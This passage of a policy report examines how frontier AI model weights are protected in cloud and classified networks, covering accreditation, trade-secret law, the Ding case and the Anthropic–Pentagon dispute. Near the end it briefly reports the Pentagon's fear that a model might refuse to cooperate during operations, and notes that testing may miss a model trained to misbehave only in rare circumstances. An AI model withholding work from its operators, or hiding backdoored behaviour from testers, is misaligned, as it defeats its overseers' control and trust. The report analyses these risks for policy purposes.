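The comparison with the CIA leaves out the oversight of the official who authorizes the cloud. Inspectors general can investigate, Congress can demand documents, and the official doesn't earn more if the system opens on time. A lab's security chief usually answers to executives who lose money every week that a training run is delayed, and may own shares too. A good security chief might still refuse to approve an unsafe cloud, but outsiders would have no way to tell which chiefs would do so.

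The draft also leaves many important choices to the lab. The lab decides which models are capable enough to need SL5 protection, how much data may leave the Weight Enclave per second, and how often to test whether someone could smuggle weights out. It chooses which of the government's SCIF rules to apply, based on the threats it considers most important. Most security standards leave some choices open, and a government official reviews the ones an agency makes. Under the draft, the people who make these choices could also approve the result, so a lab could set generous limits and still meet the standard on paper.

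A lab also knows less than the government about the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop, because much of that information is classified. Its security chief may therefore approve, in good faith, a building that an intelligence officer would reject.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. On present evidence, the case against self-certification seems stronger for the top level of security, because the approver would lack both independence and information. A competent security chief might be enough to approve a cloud that only has to withstand weaker attackers, whose methods are better known.

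#### Sharing the decision

A lab could have its security chief run the system, independent assessors test it, and someone from outside the lab sign the authorization alongside the chief. SP 800-53 has an optional control for joint authorization, in which at least one of the officials comes from another organization. The SL5 draft does not use this control, but a lab could still adopt it and give the outside signer the power to refuse.

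The signer would be hard to find, because the person would need technical skill, access to intelligence about foreign hackers, and enough independence to stop a profitable project. Government officials fit best, but they would need legal authority and would have to be willing to take the blame. A retired official might have the skill but might lack current intelligence.

Thiergart and colleagues want chips in the Weight Enclave to prove continually, with cryptographic signatures, that they run only approved code. They also want logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. An outside signer could check these records without seeing the weights, but the records wouldn't show whether the guards were paying attention or whether the approved code was safe.

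### Candidates for an outside check

An outside assessor needs a standard to assess against. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, published in February 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, compares SP 800-53, SOC 2, ISO 27001 and several other standards with the needs of a data center that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It concludes that the usual standards are not yet adequate for assessing such a data center.

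They found the standards sound for ordinary data centers but not designed for AI training. For example, the standards barely cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that a lab saves during training in case a machine fails. Each checkpoint is a complete, portable set of weights, and a long training run produces many. Conventional security tools inspect traffic entering and leaving a building, but a training cluster moves most of its data between its own chips, often too fast for those tools to inspect.

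As a result, labs either treat their clusters like ordinary data centers or invent their own controls, and nobody has a consistent way to assess them. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the catalog's high-impact baseline and adding an overlay for AI, which is roughly what the SL5 Task Force is doing. The foundation's analysis is directly about protecting weights, but it examines the standards, not any lab's compliance.

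#### NIST's draft

In July 2026, NIST published a draft, SP 800-239, in response to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides such a data center into areas for computing, storage, outside access and management, and describes the threats to each.

Weight theft is one of the threats. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" between the people who use a model, the company that owns it and the operator of the data center. The model's owner has to protect the weights on machines that the operator controls, as does any lab that rents from a cloud provider. They discuss confidential computing and limits on how fast data can leave, both of which the SL5 Standard also includes.

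The draft covers only the computing environment. A related effort covers buildings, power and cooling systems, supply chains and staff, so the draft does not yet address several of the conditions that make a classified cloud different. It also does not specify who would assess or approve a data center. The guidance is voluntary for companies, and it does not govern national security systems unless the officials responsible for them adopt it.

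NIST accepted comments until September 25, and Guo and Tomlinson's text is still an initial public draft. They describe it as groundwork for later guidelines, so a version assessors could use is probably some way off. The draft is voluntary, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that SP 800-53 became a requirement for cloud companies that sell to the government, and that the same could happen here. The paper also notes that the draft assigns more of the security duties to data center operators than to model owners. If contracts adopt that division, a lab could ask its provider for the same protections.

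#### The White House review

The federal review with the most political backing has a different purpose. President Trump ordered it on June 2 in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as part of a broader policy that includes protecting American intellectual property from theft, which might suggest an interest in protecting model weights.

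In the review, agencies measure a model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to qualify. Developers can then give government evaluators access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The program is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as a licensing system.

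The order's security requirements protect the submitted models. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* lists confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk among these requirements. The government must therefore protect a model that a lab submits, but the review doesn't assess how well the lab protects its own copy, so a lab with poorly protected weights could still take part.

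Outsiders would also have trouble learning from the results. The administration finished the framework in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Campus Technology notes that customers won't know which tests the agencies ran or what counted as passing. Five Democratic senators asked on August 3 for a public framework and an explanation of how developers could appeal. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) add that secrecy lets the government widen or narrow the review without telling the public. Authorization of a classified cloud has the same limits, but there the official's own secrets are at stake, which offers some reassurance.

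NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs a separate testing program. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let its evaluators examine models before and after release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations and that some testing can take place in classified settings. The evaluators study the models' capabilities and risks, and the announced terms don't include inspecting how the companies store the models. The program shows that labs will let government specialists handle unreleased models, and an inspection of weight security might not require that much access.

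#### State laws

State laws come closer to covering weight security. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from theft. But the law doesn't require an outside audit, and a developer has to report a theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury.

Illinois SB 315 adds the missing outside audit. How much an audit would reveal about how well weights are protected depends on the standard the auditor uses. If that standard is the lab's own safety framework, a lab that promised to stop only ordinary criminals could pass with weaker protection than a lab that promised more and failed. An auditor also reports after the fact and can't stop a training run from starting, whereas an authorizing official can refuse to let a system start operating.

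The auditor would at least have to decide what a lab's promises mean. When Habryka and Karnofsky argued over whether Anthropic's policy covered a cloud provider's own executives, no one outside the company had the job of settling the question.

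## Law, contracts and commercial interests behind the provider's good conduct

If a cloud executive ordered a team to copy a customer's secrets, everyone who knowingly took part would risk prison, and the company would risk its contracts and reputation. Guards and software can't stop people who already have access, but these risks can deter them. However, the consequences of copying an agency's secrets differ from those of copying a lab's weights.

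### What prosecutors have to prove

Prosecutors usually charge people who leak government secrets under the Espionage Act of 1917, specifically section 793 of Title 18, the federal criminal code. They have to show that someone willfully gave national defense information to a person with no right to it, or kept it without authority, but not that the leaker wanted to help another country. The section also makes it a crime to lose such material through gross negligence. Section 798 is narrower and covers classified information about codes and intercepted communications, the NSA's field.

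A lab's weights have a different protection, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes it a crime to steal trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The weights of a closed model almost certainly qualify, though if the lab asked its provider for no special precautions, a defense lawyer could argue that it hadn't taken reasonable measures.

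| Law | What the accuser must prove | Maximum penalty | Who can start a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 793 | Willfully passing on or keeping national defense information without authority | 10 years per count | Federal prosecutors |
| 18 U.S.C. 798 | Knowingly and willfully disclosing classified information about codes or communications intelligence | 10 years per count | Federal prosecutors |
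| 18 U.S.C. 1831, economic espionage | Stealing a trade secret, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or its agent | 15 years per count | Federal prosecutors |
| 18 U.S.C. 1832, trade secret theft | Stealing a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit, intending or knowing that this will injure the owner | 10 years per count | Federal prosecutors |
| Civil trade secret law | Acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret improperly | Damages, up to tripled for willful and malicious theft, and a court order to stop | The lab |
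| Contract | Breaking a promise in the agreement | Damages, up to any limit in the agreement | The lab |

The maximum sentences are similar, so the main difference is what prosecutors must prove about the thief's purpose. If a provider's technician posted a lab's weights online as a protest, not for money, prosecutors would have trouble showing that the technician meant to benefit anyone economically. Section 793 does not require that intent. Jack Teixeira, the Air National Guard technician, leaked mainly to impress an online chat group. He pleaded guilty to six counts under the section and received a 15-year sentence in 2024.

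A lab can sue a thief, or the thief's new employer, without persuading a prosecutor to act. Suing a foreign intelligence service would achieve very little, since the service would ignore the court.

A classified document remains classified even if a newspaper prints it, and officials can still punish cleared staff who mishandle it. Trade secret protection, however, ends once the information is generally known. If a lab's weights spread widely on the internet, the lab could pursue the person who took them, but might have no trade secret claim against people who downloaded them later.

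### The Linwei Ding case

Only one prosecution has tested these laws at length on a large theft of AI secrets. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and US permanent resident, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its AI supercomputers. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. A 2025 indictment put the number at more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files described Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one machine, but he took no model weights.

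Ding was also looking for work in China. A start-up called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a Zhisuan document from that November described Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed talent program later that year. While he was in China promoting the company, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was at his office.

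In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen counts he faced, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. But the judge, Vince Chhabria, still had to decide whether the evidence supported the espionage verdicts.

Before the trial, Ding argued that he couldn't be guilty of economic espionage because no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Judge Chhabria rejected this argument because section 1831 requires no contact with a government, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors still had to prove that Ding knew or intended that a government would benefit. They failed to do so, and in August Chhabria acquitted him on the seven espionage counts. He wrote that nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage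 by US judge* (2026).

Timing seems to have mattered too, because Chhabria considered what Ding knew or intended while he was copying the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. The talent program application and the Zhisuan document came later. A spy service that wanted a lab's weights could approach a provider's employee through an ordinary-looking start-up, and the employee might never learn who was paying. Prosecutors could then probably prove theft but not economic espionage.

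The theft convictions stood. In a June 2026 order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), Chhabria said there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

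Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and gave Ding a sentence longer than the standard range of zero to six months. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Federal sentencing guidelines tie the punishment for theft largely to the victim's financial loss, and a large loss was probably hard to prove because Google could still use its files. Stealing model weights might lead to a longer sentence, because a lab can show what it spent on training.

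Teixeira's sentence was about 15 times as long as Ding's. Two cases that differ in many ways can't establish a pattern, but they show that the penalty for theft may be much heavier when the secret belongs to the government.

The case also took more than three years to get from Ding's last upload to his sentencing, and he is appealing. A frontier model can lose much of its lead in that time, so a thief's customers would get most of the benefit before any court acted.

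In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Sanctions, which no company can impose, can reach people whom an American court can't bring to trial, but they don't recover what the thief took.

### An agency's power over a supplier

An agency can punish a provider without a criminal case. It can usually end a contract whenever that suits the government, paying for the work done so far but not the profit the company expected to make. It can inspect the system during the contract and withdraw its authorization. For serious misconduct, officials can bar a company from new contracts across the federal government, commonly for up to three years. A company that lies about its security to get paid may owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

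The government can also act more broadly. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes the president's February order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's models.

But an agency would find it hard to use such powers against Amazon or Microsoft. It could move its work only to the few other companies with authorized classified clouds, and Microsoft kept its contracts even after the digital escort reporting. The CIA's decision in 2020 to use five competing companies made a threat to leave any one of them somewhat more believable.

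This power doesn't come from the size of agencies' budgets. JWCC, the Defense Department's cloud contract, is capped at $9 billion over several years for all four providers combined. Anthropic alone has promised Amazon more than twelve times that amount.

### What a lab can ask for

Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud through April 2036 or pay the difference. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports these terms from the registration statement Anthropic filed for its stock market listing, and says that Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. A government agency can leave a supplier because it has lost confidence in it, but Anthropic, which spends more, would have to show a serious violation of the contract.

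Much therefore depends on what the contract counts as a material breach. Before signing, a lab could ask for a clause under which any unauthorized access to its weights by the provider's staff is one. It could also ask the provider to:

- name the employees who can reach the machines, and the programmers whose commands they run
- report any unexplained access within hours
- let an independent inspector visit without advance notice
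- bar staff who build the provider's own AI models from working on the lab's systems
- keep access logs where the provider can't alter them

Most of these would cost a provider little compared with a contract worth $110 billion. The visits would be harder to get, because other customers share the provider's buildings. A lab with a dedicated site, such as the Rainier campus that Amazon built to train and run Anthropic's models, could press for visits with more success.

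Under AWS's standard customer agreement, Amazon will not access or use a customer's content except to provide and maintain its services or to comply with the law. The agreement limits Amazon's liability to roughly what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. Large customers negotiate their own terms, and Anthropic's may well be better. But even a limit of one year's spending could fall far short of the loss from a theft. Anthropic's minimum spending averages about $11 billion a year, while the prices it proposed for its shares in November valued the company at between $900 billion and $1 trillion. A theft that cost it 5 percent of that value would do at least four times as much damage as an $11 billion limit would cover.

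A lab can gain bargaining power by using several providers. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that an April 2026 agreement lets OpenAI work with other clouds, though OpenAI must keep making capped payments to Microsoft until 2030. OpenAI can now threaten to take new work elsewhere. But a lab that also puts its weights in a second cloud gives another company's staff a chance to steal them. Using the second provider only for less sensitive work would avoid much of this risk but weaken the threat to move.

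### Providers that invest in labs and compete with them

Amazon would have little commercial use for an intelligence report, so the CIA has to worry about disloyal employees and careless engineering but hardly at all about Amazon's business strategy. A software company such as Palantir, which runs its products inside Amazon's classified regions, has a little more reason to worry. An AI lab's weights, however, would be useful to its cloud provider, because all three providers build competing models and have invested in labs.

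| Provider | Stake in a lab | Minimum cloud spending by Anthropic | Own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% of Anthropic | $110 billion through 2036 | Nova |
| Google | 13.7% of Anthropic | $114.5 billion through 2033 | Gemini |
| Microsoft | About 24% of OpenAI | $44.9 billion | MAI |

The Anthropic stakes are projections for after the listing, from an amended filing of November 2026 described in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's stake could rise to 23.8 percent if it converted all its loans to Anthropic into shares. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was about 27 percent in October 2025 and has since shrunk, according to Infobae. The spending commitments are from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

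Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic don't let them give it orders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says their class of stock has no voting rights except where the law requires it, and that the founders' company will hold 50.1 percent of the voting power on most matters. An independent trust generally elects the majority of the board. Amazon has no board seat or board observer, according to NDTV Profit.

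OpenAI's position is different because its provider, Microsoft, already has lawful access. Under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models, including their weights, until 2032. OpenAI can still worry about leaks from Microsoft, but it can hardly treat Microsoft as an outsider for the models those terms cover.

A stake in an AI lab gives a cloud provider some reason to protect the lab. If a foreign state stole Claude's weights and sold cheap access to the model, Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic would lose value. A stake does much less to discourage a provider from using the weights itself. Suppose Google secretly used them to improve Gemini, and this moved $10 billion in value from Anthropic to Google. Google would lose about $1.4 billion through its shares in Anthropic and still be $8.6 billion better off.

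Anthropic acknowledges part of this conflict in its filing. According to Hindustan Times, the company describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they can see its prices and commercial terms and might favor their own models. These are commercial risks, and companies list almost every risk they can think of in such filings. The article doesn't mention any fear that a provider might take the weights.

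Anthropic would also find it hard to confront a provider publicly, because sales through the three clouds made up 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. If its security team suspected a provider's staff of misconduct, its managers would have to consider the sales a confrontation could put at risk, and might settle the matter quietly.

### What a provider would lose

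The best argument for trusting a cloud provider with model weights is that no sensible provider would risk copying them, because customers pay it to leave their data alone. A bank that learned Amazon had copied a customer's model would have to wonder whether its own records had been copied too. Amazon (2026) reports that in the third quarter AWS had annualized sales of $184 billion and earned $17.8 billion, or 63 percent, of the company's $28.1 billion operating income. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, brought in about 36 percent of Microsoft's revenue in the same quarter.

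Providers also earn a great deal from the labs through legitimate business. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in one quarter, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. A competitor's weights seem to be worth little compared with such sums, particularly to Google, whose own models are close to the frontier. This is a strong argument that a provider's board would not approve stealing them.

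The argument from reputation is much weaker for employees. Ding's theft hurt Google, but he expected to profit from it, and any damage to Google's reputation fell on the company rather than on him. A provider's employee who sold weights to a foreign buyer would be in the same position. Reputation also does not protect a lab against theft that nobody discovers. In an ordinary region, as Habryka pointed out, the provider's own staff control many of the records that would reveal a theft, so the provider has the most reason to fear for its reputation where the customer can check on it.

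Concern for reputation also seems to discourage deliberate theft more than carelessness. Azure's revenue grew 48 percent in the year to September 2026, which began just after ProPublica's reports on digital escorts. Customers either forgave Microsoft or found it too expensive to move. They might react differently to a provider that stole from them, but no case has tested this with any of the three companies.

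A stock market listing would make it harder for a lab to keep quiet about a cybersecurity incident. American public companies must disclose such an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The company makes that decision, though, and it can sometimes delay disclosure if the attorney general finds that disclosing the incident would endanger national security.

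### Protections that need a government

A lab can write better contracts, sue thieves and keep good records for prosecutors, but it can't give its weights the legal status of a state secret. The executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Section 793 of the Espionage Act doesn't use the word "classified", but courts have generally limited it to information the government keeps closely guarded. Weights that a lab trains with its own money and keeps to itself would fall outside both.

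Congress could change this, and has done something similar before. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a private citizen with no government contract. A similar law for model weights would bring much heavier penalties, but it would also let the government decide who may work on them. A narrower law would make it a crime to steal the weights of the most capable models, whatever the thief's purpose. Prosecutors would not have to prove purpose, the question on which the espionage case against Ding failed, and the law would also cover a technician who leaks weights as a protest.

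The Commerce Department could act without a new law by using export controls, which make it illegal to send controlled technology abroad without a license. A willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors don't have to prove that a foreign government benefited. In January 2025 the department issued a rule covering the weights of the most capable closed models, but it dropped the rule that May.

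In June 2026 the U.S. government put export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reuters reports that Anthropic switched the models off for every customer to be sure of complying, until the government lifted the restrictions. Export rules can also apply inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as exporting it to that person's country. A lab that asked for export controls to protect its models might therefore need licenses for many of its own researchers.

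## Frontier models already running in classified networks

A lab's weights aren't legally state secrets, but copies of several labs' weights are already inside classified networks. Agencies wanted to use commercial models on secret material that couldn't leave those networks, so the models had to be brought in. The labs wanted government customers, and any extra protection for the weights was a side effect. Still, these deployments are the closest thing so far to a trial of the arrangement.

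### From GPT-4 to the Pentagon's agreements

In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 into its Top Secret cloud for the intelligence agencies, after 18 months of work. Microsoft executive William Chappell said the model could read users' files but did not learn from them. About 10,000 people could in theory get access, though the agencies still had to test and accredit the system.

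This is weaker evidence for trusting a provider than it may seem, because Microsoft already had OpenAI's weights. It had a license to the models and was running them in its commercial cloud.

Anthropic followed in November 2024, when it announced with Palantir and Amazon that agencies could use Claude on Secret material. Palantir supplied the accredited software platform, which ran on Amazon's cloud. Amazon already served Claude from its ordinary cloud, so the weights again went to a provider that had them. Anthropic claims to have been the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks, presumably because it counts GPT-4's arrival as Microsoft's deployment and not OpenAI's.

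The early models were commercially available to anyone. Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) mentions Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which government customers accessed through Amazon's hosting. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a custom family of models adapted to better handle classified material, intelligence documents, foreign languages and cybersecurity data. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, agencies at the highest level of national security were already using these models, and only people who work in classified environments could access them.

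At least one copy went to a government-owned machine instead of a cloud provider. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the laboratory later moved Venado to a classified network.

On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* adds an eighth, Oracle. The companies are to supply their technology for "lawful operational use" in the department's Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 environments.

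The second label, IL7, is puzzling because the department's public cloud guide stops at IL6, the level for Secret. The announcement doesn't define IL7, but vendors and reporters generally use it for systems above Secret, which in practice means Top Secret and the compartments within it. Far fewer of the rules for those systems are public.

Eight companies sounds like a lot of evidence that labs trust classified clouds with their weights. Much of it falls away on inspection:

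- Nvidia's agreement centers on its Nemotron models, according to TechSpot. These are open models, so anyone can download the weights and there is nothing to steal.
- Reflection also works on open models, and had not yet released one when it signed.
- Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the computing on which the models run.
- Google can run its own models on its own equipment, and has offered its Gemini models on its air-gapped racks since 2025.

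That leaves OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI lab xAI, as the companies most likely to be trusting someone else's machines with closed weights. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that users of Maven, the military's main platform for organizing intelligence, had newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

The department also says in its release that more than 1.3 million of its personnel have used GenAI.mil, its official AI platform. That figure does not measure use of AI on classified networks. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes GenAI.mil as an unclassified tool, with different suppliers and security levels from the classified systems.

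### CoreWeave and Leidos

CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the biggest labs, has never run a classified region. In July 2026 it announced a plan with Leidos, a large defense contractor, under which it would offer its AI cloud to intelligence and defense agencies from data centers that the government has approved as SCIFs. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that Leidos will handle accreditation, secure architecture, cyber operations and adapting the system to its users' missions, and considers clearance the main obstacle, rather than a shortage of chips.

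This division of labor might interest a lab because it suggests that a company can supply the technology and hire a contractor that already knows how to get a building and a system approved. A lab could probably hire the same expertise, but it couldn't get a SCIF approved without a government sponsor, and CoreWeave gets one only because its customers are agencies. The plan is also recent, and an announcement isn't evidence that the system will work or that officials will authorize it.

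### How a model enters and what happens to it there

Companies rarely explain how their models get into classified networks. Anthropic is the exception because a lawsuit over its dispute with the Pentagon made the details public. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out facts that the government did not contest.

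Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it provides the model to the department or a main contractor. The cloud provider and the department then test the model's security and evaluate it before it is approved for operational use. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the department's feedback.

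How the weights physically get into the network isn't public. They probably go in as other software does, through a one-way device or on an encrypted drive. One-way transfer suits an air gap, because nothing has to leave the network when the people using the model are already inside it.

A deployed model's weights stay fixed during use, so it can work on a secret report without learning from it. Any memory of earlier conversations has to come from separate software that stores the text. Secrets therefore don't build up inside the model, which is convenient for an agency that may later want to discard it. But fine-tuning, meaning further training on the agency's own documents, could leave traces of classified material in the weights, and the lab could hardly expect to get those weights back.

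According to Lin, Claude models can't be patched like software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. Every upgrade therefore means sending another full set of weights through the delivery route and running another round of tests. This process protects the agency against a hasty or malicious change, but classified users may be behind commercial customers when testing takes a while.

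Anthropic has much less control over a copy in a classified network than over one it serves commercially:

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for harmful use | Software detects it in real time and can sometimes intervene | Software records a risk score for prompts but can't intervene |
| What Anthropic sees of this | Activity it considers harmful | Nothing, because it can't read the scores |
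| Limits on use | A usage policy, partly backed by the software | A looser usage policy that only the contract enforces |
| Stopping or changing the model | Anthropic can do it | Anthropic can't do it |

Anthropic also can't view the department's prompts. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told an appeals court in a separate filing that it had no "kill switch" for models it had deployed there.

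The government may well prefer it this way, but a lab worried about theft can't inspect the access logs, watch for unusual traffic or shut the machines down if something looks wrong. If a technician at the provider copied the weights, the lab would find out only if the government or the contractor noticed and chose to tell it. An ordinary commercial region gives a lab less protection against outsiders but more opportunity to do its own checks.

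Whether the lab has cleared staff inside the network depends on the deal. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, so the company could support classified projects with its own staff. On the facts before Lin, however, that support did not include running the machines. OpenAI said in early 2026 that its agreement with the department would keep cleared OpenAI personnel involved and leave the company in charge of its own safety software. In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that software "safety theater." He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI.

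The 18 months are much longer than the roughly six months in which the SL5 Task Force hopes a lab could switch to its strictest protections after deciding to. A lab that wanted cleared staff for this switch would therefore have to win classified work and start the vetting long before it needed them.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the fall of 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

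Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. It said it had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the department move to another supplier if the two sides couldn't agree.

The department argued that a supplier should not be able to veto the military's lawful decisions. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company for real-time permission if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the department acted, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Even so, a commander might reasonably worry about depending on software whose maker disapproves of the commander's actions.

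At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department shut a company out of sensitive systems. He also warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later.

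### Removing Claude from government systems

How quickly agencies could comply depended on how they used Claude. Several civilian agencies cut off access within hours or days, and by the end of the following week the Treasury no longer offered Anthropic's models. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until September 1, to remove the models from all systems and networks.

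The Pentagon missed it. Michael said on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work, including all of Maven, had moved to other models, according to Vincent. But people who had worked with the Pentagon told the BBC that Claude was still in wide use, including in operations against Iran, until the week before the department announced that it had stopped using it. Prensa Libre carries the BBC's account in *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* dates the end of that use to eight months after the designation.

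Lauren Kahn, a former defense official, told the BBC that the delay shows these models are not "plug and play". Rebuilding the software around Claude seems to have taken the most time. The government decided when to remove the model, and Anthropic could neither speed up the removal nor prevent it.

Anthropic also could not check what happened to the weights. Someone inside the network has to delete them and any backups, and a lab that can't log in has to trust the government that this was done. A lab that used a classified region only to protect its weights would want the right to witness their deletion or sole control of the decryption key.

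Michael, by contrast, called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whoever the supplier was, and said it now wanted several. Using several models makes sense for the military, but it weakens each lab's position in negotiating how the government should protect its weights.

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic was incomplete. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, officials were discussing Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos. Michael called the model a "separate national security moment".

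### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In California, Lin ruled on August 27 that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. She also found that the first statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, did not apply to the company. But she noted that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, so the ruling gave Anthropic no right to keep its models on the Pentagon's networks.

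The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the second statute as not requiring a malicious supplier. It was enough that the department reasonably feared Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this statute required malice too.

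The courts also differed on what Anthropic could do to its model. By then the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court still found a risk, because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates. Lin had put more weight on the department's chance to test each replacement before using it. The appeals court's concern has some basis, because testing can catch a model that behaves badly on ordinary prompts but is much less likely to catch one trained to misbehave only in rare circumstances.

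On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work.

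Habryka worried that a cloud provider inside a lab's trust boundary could steal the weights. The Pentagon complained of the reverse risk, that a lab inside the Pentagon's trust boundary could corrupt or withhold the model. When a lab's weights run on a government network, each side has to trust the other, and a contract that satisfies one may leave the other exposed.

### The least protected copy

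These deployments show that a lab can place a copy of its weights under classified protection if a government customer wants the model and the lab accepts losing visibility into that copy. The largest labs can meet both conditions. But a thief needs only one copy and will target whichever is easiest to steal.

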